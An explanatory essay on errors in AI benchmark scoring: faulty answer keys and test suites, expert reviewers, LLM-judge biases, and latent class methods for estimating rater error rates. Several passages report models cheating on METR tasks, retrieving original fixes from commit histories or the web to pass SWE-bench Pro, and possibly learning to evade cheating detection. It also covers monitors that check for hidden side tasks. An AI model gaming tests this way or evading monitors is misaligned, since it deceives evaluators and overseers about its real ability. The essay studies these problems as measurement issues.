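If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores 72%, and one that solves 80% scores 64%. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and a perfect model would score only 80%. The revision of FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest relaying Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar.

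Wrong answer keys matter most near the top of the scale, where people take a plateau in scores as a sign that models have reached their limit. They can also change how models rank if the errors are concentrated in a branch of mathematics that one model is good at, or if a model has seen the wrong answers in training.

If an AI reviewer makes the same mistake as the tested model, it may flag a correct answer key as wrong. Anyone who accepted the flag would then change the key to match the mistake. Epoch AI's human review was a safeguard against this.

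### Test suites

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. The change counts as correct if the code then passes tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests failed before the original repair, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

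A test suite is also a rater, and it can make mistakes. It can reject correct changes because its tests are too strict, which lowers its sensitivity, or accept incomplete changes because its tests check too little, which lowers its specificity.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

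In 49 of these problems, the tests required a detail that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 26 problems, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One original repair fixed three bugs, and its tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

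The 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and impossible tests are one reason for failing. By Bayes' rule,

share flawed among failures = share flawed overall × P(failure | flawed) / P(failure)

The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%) and found 82 that were flawed. If those were the only flawed problems in the benchmark, the overall share would be 16.4%, and selecting failures for the audit would have inflated it by a factor of 3.6 (1/0.276). The true share is probably somewhat higher, since nobody audited the other 362 problems. Few of those can have tests that are impossible to pass, because o3 passed them consistently, but some could have tests that are too lenient. The audit was likely to miss lenient tests because they make passes more likely, and it excluded problems that o3 passed consistently.

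If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models would have had at most 2.7 percentage points left to gain. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Either the engineers had misjudged some of those tasks, or the model had information that was missing from the task descriptions.

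OpenAI favours the second explanation and has some direct evidence for it. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, over 15 turns per task, to test what they remembered. One LLM judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Every model tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. These results don't show how many of the 31 passes came from memory, but they make a pass on a flawed task poor evidence of skill.

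OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then reviewed tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

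The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is closer to OpenAI's result than it looks, because OpenAI's "broken" category includes tasks whose tests check too little, which a model can easily pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Without these tasks, the engineers' figure falls to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%, near the top of the independent audit's range.

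Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were not broken, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, but the engineers saw leniency as the main issue in only about 69 tasks. For others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the original repair or looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

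Even a sound test suite checks only part of a repair's quality. A project's maintainers might refuse to merge a change that passes every test, for example because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code.

### Human experts

The audit of SWE-bench Verified is also evidence that expert reviewers miss flaws. Three engineers had reviewed every problem before OpenAI accepted it, yet at least 82 of the 500 accepted problems had flaws that a later, larger group considered serious. Adding reviewers does help. If each engineer has a 40% chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others, a group of three will miss it 22% of the time and a group of six 5% of the time. But a flaw that is hard to see from the description and the tests will be hard for every reviewer to see, so adding reviewers will help less than in the independent case. Reviewers can use a capable model's failed attempts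 to work out where to look, but far fewer of these were available in 2024.

In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken and to give several reasons. Their judgements matched the agents' in 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative, but the engineers may equally have been too severe. There was no third verdict to use as a reference label, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The engineers had to form their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, but they had access to it, so their final labels were not fully independent of it.

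Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit does not show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If engineers had checked a random sample of 100 of those tasks and found none broken, the share of broken tasks among all 445 would very likely be below 3%, or about 13 tasks.

Experts have a harder job when the answer is a whole proof. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. Reviewing a typical proof for a journal takes half a year or more. The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper "with minor revisions". Some proofs were so close to this standard that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

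The disagreement over borderline proofs was partly about which standard to apply. A chart published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows the grade each reviewer gave each system on each problem. It uses one category for answers that needed minor revisions, whether for mathematical errors or inadequate citations. A missing citation matters to a journal, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the system can prove the theorem. Publishing each grade lets readers apply their own standard. If a system had five clearly correct proofs out of ten and two borderline ones, they could report 50% or 70% and say which rule they had used.

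Two days may be too short for reviewers to find a subtle gap in a long proof, and such a gap would make the proof wrong under any standard. A slower review of the accepted proofs would show how often reviewers missed one.

For some tasks, an expert's opinion is the only measure of success. OpenAI points to its benchmark GDPval as a model for future evaluations. Experts in each field write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. This approach avoids tests that depend on the name of a function, but the score then depends on how consistently the reviewers apply their standards. OpenAI also acknowledges that the approach takes a lot of resources.

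Research tasks are an extreme case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Their verdicts are valuable because they know their subject better than almost anyone, but they also have their own answer and may be harder on an approach that differs from it.

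Two verdicts are also a very small sample. Authors who would accept half of such work would still reject two results in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers repeated one case study with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. This makes it less likely that the failure was specific to one model, but it does not show whether other experts would have agreed with the authors. It would help to have outside reviewers judge both the agents' work and the authors' own without being told who produced each.

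METR has moved in the same direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its evaluations of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A result of zero depends less on the exact standard than a result near the middle would, because a somewhat more generous panel might still have accepted very few. It could still reflect METR's particular view of what makes an evaluation good.

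In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This directly tests models as judges, in a field where experts often disagree. A low score could mean that a model reasons poorly about arguments, or that its standards differ from those used to set the reference scores.

### LLM judges

Factors unrelated to task completion may affect an LLM judge's verdict. Researchers have paid most attention to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge itself wrote it.

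Position bias is the easiest to test for, because swapping two answers should never change which is better. Anand's judges, described earlier, favoured the answer that came first. An evaluator can show every pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge chooses the same answer twice. Randomising the order removes the first answer's advantage on average, but it leaves many individual verdicts wrong.

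Length bias is harder to detect, because a longer answer may be more complete. Comparing the average length of winning and losing answers therefore can't establish a bias. A better test is to pad an answer with sentences that repeat its content. If the judge then prefers the padded version, it is responding to length. Removing padding from long answers is a useful second check, because it would show whether the judge had just reacted to clumsy additions.

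Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of closely related models. A judge that prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased, since they may be better. The test requires reference labels, so that an evaluator can compare answers of equal quality:

self-preference = P(judge accepts | own answer, wrong) − P(judge accepts | other model's answer, wrong)

Suppose two models each complete 60% of their tasks, and a judge from the first model's family accepts 95% of the correct results from both. It also accepts 20% of the first model's failures but only 8% of the second's. The first model's measured success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%, and the second's is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 60%, so the judge creates a five-point gap between models that perform equally well. A second judge from another company would help, unless it shared the first judge's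 errors. Judges may also make more errors on long agent transcripts.

Anthropic's index of automated research is an important case of a company using its models to judge work by the same model family. In September 2026, the company published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

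The low figure for February limits how much a constant bias could explain. The measured share is the sum of true and false positives:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The February figure was no higher than 1%, so the judge's specificity was at least 99%, assuming the judge was more likely to give a positive verdict when one was due than when one wasn't. If its error rates were the same in August, false positives could account for no more than about one of the 26 points.

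The argument fails if the error rates changed. A newer judge might apply the word "leads" more loosely, and newer versions of Claude might write reports that make their contribution look larger. Using one fixed judge to rate the records from both months would address the first problem. To address the second, people would have to rate a sample of the same records without seeing the judge's verdicts. They might also disagree with the definition of "leads", since a person who sets the goal and rejects bad results could reasonably claim to have led the work.

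METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used human judgement instead. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This does not check the 26%, because it measures the speed of progress rather than the share of work led by Claude.

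Other experts can't easily check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most valuable in these circumstances, but a second group of raters would need access to the same material. METR did secure the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know when a finding relies on evidence they can't see.

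OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable estimates for the company's own research. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. If a company's agents did only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would increase average success from 36% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either. Comparing success on the same kinds of task in both months would distinguish improvement in the agents from a shift to easier work.

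### Detecting cheating and scoring it

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a result can vary widely even when everyone agrees on whether the tests were passed. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

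The size of the difference comes partly from how METR calculates a horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on each task and related the model's success to those times. The calculation fits a curve of the form

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. If β is small, success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

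In this invented example, a model makes 20 runs at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in nine, cheats in five and fails in six. With β fixed at 0.6, the three rules give these results:

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6.3 hours |
| Excluded | 9 of 15 (60%) | 12.8 hours |
| Successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 21.3 hours |

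GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, much more than in the example. One reason is that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation beyond nearly all the data. Excluding the cheating runs made this worse because it left no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the upper end of the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate was 11,400 hours.

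Estimates can be very uncertain even when the model doesn't cheat. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. But a confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring rule. Under METR's standard rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 to 40 hours, which includes neither of the other two estimates, so readers who saw only that interval would have underestimated the uncertainty.

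Deciding whether a run involved cheating is a factual judgement with an error rate. Someone with the full record can usually check a verdict against METR's definition of cheating, though some tasks may be unclear about what they disallow. Under the standard rule, the recorded success rate is

recorded success = s × (1 − f) + c × (1 − d)

where s is the share of runs with an honest success, c is the share that pass by cheating, d is the share of cheating runs that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest successes that it wrongly flags. In the example, s is 0.45 and c is 0.25. A detector that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest successes would record a success rate of 48%, which gives a horizon of 7.2 hours instead of the correct 6.3. If it caught only 40% of the cheating, the horizon would be 11.5 hours.

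If all the cheating runs passed their tests, errors in detecting cheating don't affect the figure that counts cheating as success, because every pass counts whether or not it was honest. Such errors most directly affect the lowest figure, which is 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and too low if it mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating.

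Evaluators rely partly on LLM judges to detect cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. How well a judge does this may depend on its strength relative to the model it monitors. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was pursuing a hidden second task besides the assigned one, and accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. Pursuing a hidden task is not the same as cheating, but the finding suggests that evaluators should remeasure a cheating detector's error rates for each new model.

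Even if all cheating were detected, there would still be three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, because each scoring rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks as instructed. It also gives a lower bound on how often the model could have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives an upper bound on that rate. Excluding the runs with cheating gives the right rate only if the model, unable to cheat, would have done as well on them as on comparable runs where it did not cheat. That is doubtful if models cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them.

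Evaluators can avoid choosing between these rules by closing the loophole and running the test again. Hyrax (2026), an industry blog, describes such an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor built an agent to check how models had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes at its highest setting came from retrieving the original repair from the project's history or the public web. Cursor then blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The second and third rows of the table follow from these figures if no failed run retrieved a repair.

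| Treatment of runs that retrieved the repair | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 87.1% |
| Excluded | about 71% |
| Counted as failures | about 32% |
| New runs with access blocked | 73.0% |

Counting retrieval as failure would have greatly understated the model's ability, since it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the repair. Excluding the runs gave nearly the right answer here. It may not do so on other benchmarks, and this would be hard to check on METR's because so few long tasks remained. The Cursor result also depends on an automated agent's judgement of which repairs the model had retrieved, although the 73.0% figure does not.

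A time horizon measured with the loopholes closed would be the most useful single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The rate of cheating also matters to anyone who plans to let the model work unsupervised. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence that rate, so evaluators would have to measure it under instructions like those the model will receive in use. METR also writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far less tendency to cheat, because they may have learned to evade detection.

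## Estimating error rates without reference labels

Answer keys and test suites can be wrong, and many judgements have none. Two raters who often agree may still often be wrong, so their agreement can't replace reference labels. With three raters, an analyst can calculate each rater's error rates from the verdicts alone if their errors are conditionally independent given the true label. The usual tool is a latent class model, which treats the truth about each item as a hidden category. The analyst estimates the prevalence and error rates that best fit the verdicts.

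### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented such a model for patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true answer may be unavailable. The difficulty is circular. With the true answers, an analyst could count each observer's errors, and with the error rates, the analyst could work out which answers were probably true. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. For yes/no verdicts, the steps are:

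1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence π and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each item is positive, given all its verdicts. This is the expectation step. The odds are π/(1 − π), multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for each rater who said "yes" and by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for each rater who said "no".
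4. Return to step 2, but count each item as partly positive and partly negative, according to its probability. Stop when the figures no longer change.

When there are more than two possible answers, each rater's errors have to be described by a table of probabilities instead of two rates. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that combines crowd workers' labels, describes such a table.

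In this invented example, raters A, B and C judge 10,000 items, 30% of which are truly positive. The raters' errors are independent. Each cell for a rater gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| | Prevalence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From majority vote | 29.5% | 83% / 91% | 82% / 87% | 79% / 83% |
| After one more pass | 29.0% | 81% / 89% | 78% / 85% | 74% / 81% |
| Final values (the true ones) | 30.0% | 80% / 90% | 75% / 85% | 70% / 80% |

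Majority vote overstates the accuracy of all three raters, because each rater's verdict helps decide the label used to score that rater. It also ignores differences in accuracy between raters. It counts as negative all 656 items on which only A says "yes", whereas the algorithm gives each of them a 17% probability of being positive on the first pass and 27% at the end, since A is the most accurate rater. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way of finding the estimates.

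### Why three raters are enough

The algorithm finds the answer without showing why one exists. Explicit formulas exist for three raters, and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) apply them to LLM judges in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The formulas use J, which is a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This equals the rate at which the rater says "yes" to positive items minus the rate at which they say "yes" to negative ones. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. In the example, J is 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C.

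The covariance of A and B is the share of items to which both say "yes", minus the share that would result if their verdicts were unrelated. Both say "yes" to 19.05% of the items, and separately they say "yes" to 31% and 33%, so the covariance is 0.1905 − 0.31 × 0.33 = 0.0882. If their errors are conditionally independent, their verdicts vary together only because both respond to the truth. The covariance is then the variance of the truth, π(1 − π), scaled by how strongly each rater responds to it:

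cov(A,B) = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

The third central moment T is obtained by taking each rater's verdict (1 or 0) minus that rater's average, multiplying the three results for each item, and averaging over the items:

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J_A × J_B × J_C

An analyst who has only the verdicts would observe these four numbers:

| cov(A,B) | cov(A,C) | cov(B,C) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0882 | 0.0735 | 0.0630 | 0.01764 |

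The prevalence comes from a ratio in which all three values of J cancel:

T² / [cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) × cov(B,C)] = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)] = 1/[π(1 − π)] − 4

The left side is 0.762, so π(1 − π) = 1/4.762 = 0.21, and π is either 0.3 or 0.7. A second ratio isolates A:

cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) / cov(B,C) = π(1 − π) × J_A² = 0.1029

Dividing by 0.21 gives J_A² = 0.49, so J_A is 0.7 if A is better than chance. The first covariance then gives J_B = 0.0882/(0.21 × 0.7) = 0.6, and the second gives J_C = 0.0735/(0.21 × 0.7) = 0.5. Because T and all three values of J are positive, 1 − 2π must be positive, so the prevalence is 0.3 rather than 0.7.

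The analyst splits J into sensitivity and specificity using how often each rater says "yes". A's false-positive rate is A's overall share of "yes" answers minus πJ, or 0.31 − 0.21 = 0.10, so A's specificity is 90% and sensitivity is 80%.

The estimates depend on the assumption that raters are better than chance. If the prevalence were 0.7 and the values of J were −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5, all four observed numbers would be the same, but every rater would usually be wrong. Collecting more verdicts could not distinguish the two cases. It is enough, though, to know that one of the raters is better than chance, because the covariances are positive and so all three values of J have the same sign.

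Two raters do not suffice, because their verdicts supply only three independent numbers (two "yes" shares and one covariance) for five unknowns. The verdicts of A and B alone would fit the true values, but they would fit these equally well:

| | Prevalence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30% | 80% / 90% | 75% / 85% |
| Alternative | 50% | 60% / 98% | 63% / 97% |

With a third rater, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. The estimates can still be very noisy in a small sample, especially if one rater performs close to chance, because the calculation then divides by a covariance near zero.

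### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two raters. They applied two tests to two populations with different disease prevalences. Cross-tabulating the test results gives three independent proportions per population, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The mirror solution, which swaps diseased and healthy, still fits equally well, so the analyst has to assume that one of the tests is better than chance.

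Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates are close to the rates in 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, reported in the same sanatorium study, where the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

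Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume conditional independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests work in related ways, so the good result is a little surprising. Because the check used patients with confirmed disease, it covered only missed cases, not false positives.

The method worked less well in a legal application. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a 1998 analysis in which Gastwirth and Sinclair treated judge and jury as the two tests, and burglary and car theft as the two populations. The estimated rate at which judges would convict the innocent was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer also doubts that the error rates were constant, because cases differ in difficulty and strength of evidence.

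An evaluator could use the same design with two LLM judges and two sets of agent transcripts, one from easy tasks and one from hard ones, but the assumption of equal error rates would be doubtful here too. In an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges' sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of transcripts to 18–48% on the longest third. If hard tasks produce longer transcripts, some of the judges' lost sensitivity would appear in the estimates as a lower success rate.

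### When raters share errors

Suppose A and B rely on the same shortcut. Their individual error rates are unchanged, but whatever the true label, the probability that both say "yes" is 3 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent. C's errors remain independent of theirs. The covariance of A and B rises from 0.0882 to 0.1182, and the other three observed numbers stay the same. An analyst who still assumes independence gets the estimates in the second row of this table.

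| | Prevalence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30% | 80% / 90% | 75% / 85% | 70% / 80% |
| Estimates that assume independence | 32% | 85% / 95% | 79% / 89% | 64% / 79% |

A and B appear more accurate than they are, while C, whose errors are independent of theirs, appears less accurate. This can't be detected from the data, because the false model has seven unknowns, which can reproduce the seven numbers exactly, and so it fits as well as the true one.

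With four raters there are 15 numbers and only nine unknowns, so the analyst can test independence and may be able to reject it. That leaves the question of what to assume instead. The errors might come from items that are hard for everyone, from a shortcut that two raters share, or from a habit that matters only on negative items. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also showed that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not identify the right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, puts the difficulty at ten or fewer tests, which would include most panels of LLM judges. (According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and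 Dodd later found that trusted labels for a small percentage of cases remove most of this sensitivity to the assumed dependence.)

Spencer gives two examples in which researchers later had access to the correct classifications. In the first, 666 people took three hearing tests. The table compares the tests' error rates measured against a trusted diagnosis with those estimated by a latent class model that assumed the tests erred independently.

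| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, measured | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| False positives, estimated | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Missed cases, measured | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |
| Missed cases, estimated | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |

In the second, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about bad grades at university, and the registrar's records showed who had received one. Of the graduates with a bad grade on record, 26.2% did not report it on the first question, but the model estimated 2.1%. People who forget or conceal a bad grade presumably do so however the question is worded, so the model counts their consistent denials as correct.

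Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, gives a general reason why such estimates tend to be too low. The hidden category in the model is whatever best explains the agreement between raters, and it may differ from the truth. Suppose that, once this category is known, the truth gives no further information about the verdicts. A rater's true false-positive rate is then a weighted average of the rater's "yes" rates in the model's two categories. The model's estimate is the rate in its negative category, which is the lower of the two, so it cannot be too high. The same argument applies to missed cases. When the condition fails, an estimated error rate can be too high, as it was for rater C above.

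In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived explicit formulas for three tests. They concluded that the estimates have no basis when the independence assumption fails, and advised against using the approach in practice. That advice seems too strict for raters whose errors have different sources, but LLM judges are unlikely to meet that condition.

### How many votes a panel is worth

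Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far LLM judges depart from independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The 1,000 items came from a collection called MNLI, and the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli recorded each judge's errors, calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, and used the average correlation φ̄ in a formula from survey sampling:

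effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges. With k = 9 and φ̄ = 0.391, the effective number is 2.18, which means the average error of the nine judges varies about as much as that of two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

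Kohli then tried to get more accurate verdicts from the same votes. One method was Dawid and Skene's, and another weighted each judge by its accuracy, which requires reference labels. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on MNLI, two other collections of sentence pairs, and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
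| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four collections, but identifying that judge required reference labels.

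These results count a verdict as an error whenever it differs from the human majority, but many of the items are ambiguous. Kohli drew a third of them from those on which people disagreed most. All nine judges disagreed with the majority on 51 items, 36 of them in that third. On 22 of the 51, no answer had the support of half the annotators. On average, about 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

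Faulty reference labels can greatly distort this measure. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes/no task are wrong, and nine judges each err independently on 10% of the items. A wrong label turns every correct verdict on that item into an apparent error. The judges' apparent errors would therefore have a correlation of 0.39, and the formula would give 2.2 effective judges even though all nine were independent. Kohli's judges chose among three answers and had a higher error rate, so this calculation does not explain the result, but it shows how large the effect could be.

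Ambiguity cannot fully explain the low effective number of votes that Kohli found. The number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the labels do not come from a vote among 100 readers. Kohli's comparison with people, who appeared to provide four to six effective votes out of ten, is less convincing. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from each item's pool, which makes the raters independent once the item is fixed. The simulation therefore could not have revealed a bias that particular people share across items.

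*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested ten judges on RewardBench, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate (92% against 63%), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

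The figure for frontier judges is more vulnerable to faulty labels than the figure for open models, because accurate judges make few errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 3.3% of the pairs, the judges would appear 92% accurate and have a correlation of 0.56, exactly as measured. For the open models, the same explanation would require about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little change, but they report this for the open models, where little change is expected.

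Another of their results suggests that faulty labels are only part of the explanation. The errors of frontier judges and open models had a correlation of 0.07. A wrong label counts against both groups, so if 5% of labels were wrong, that alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.1. Checking by hand the pairs that all three frontier judges got "wrong" would settle the question, and there cannot be many among the 400.

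As Hossain and colleagues point out, the effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority verdict is. Adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. If errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can even fall while majority verdicts get worse.

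Shared errors also affect comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues drew panels of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better. The difference was significant in 79% of panels when they treated each vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. An evaluator who has ten verdicts on each of 100 items should therefore calculate the standard error from 100 observations, not 1,000.

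There is also evidence that models make correlated errors on tasks other than judging. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time.

### Asking one judge many times

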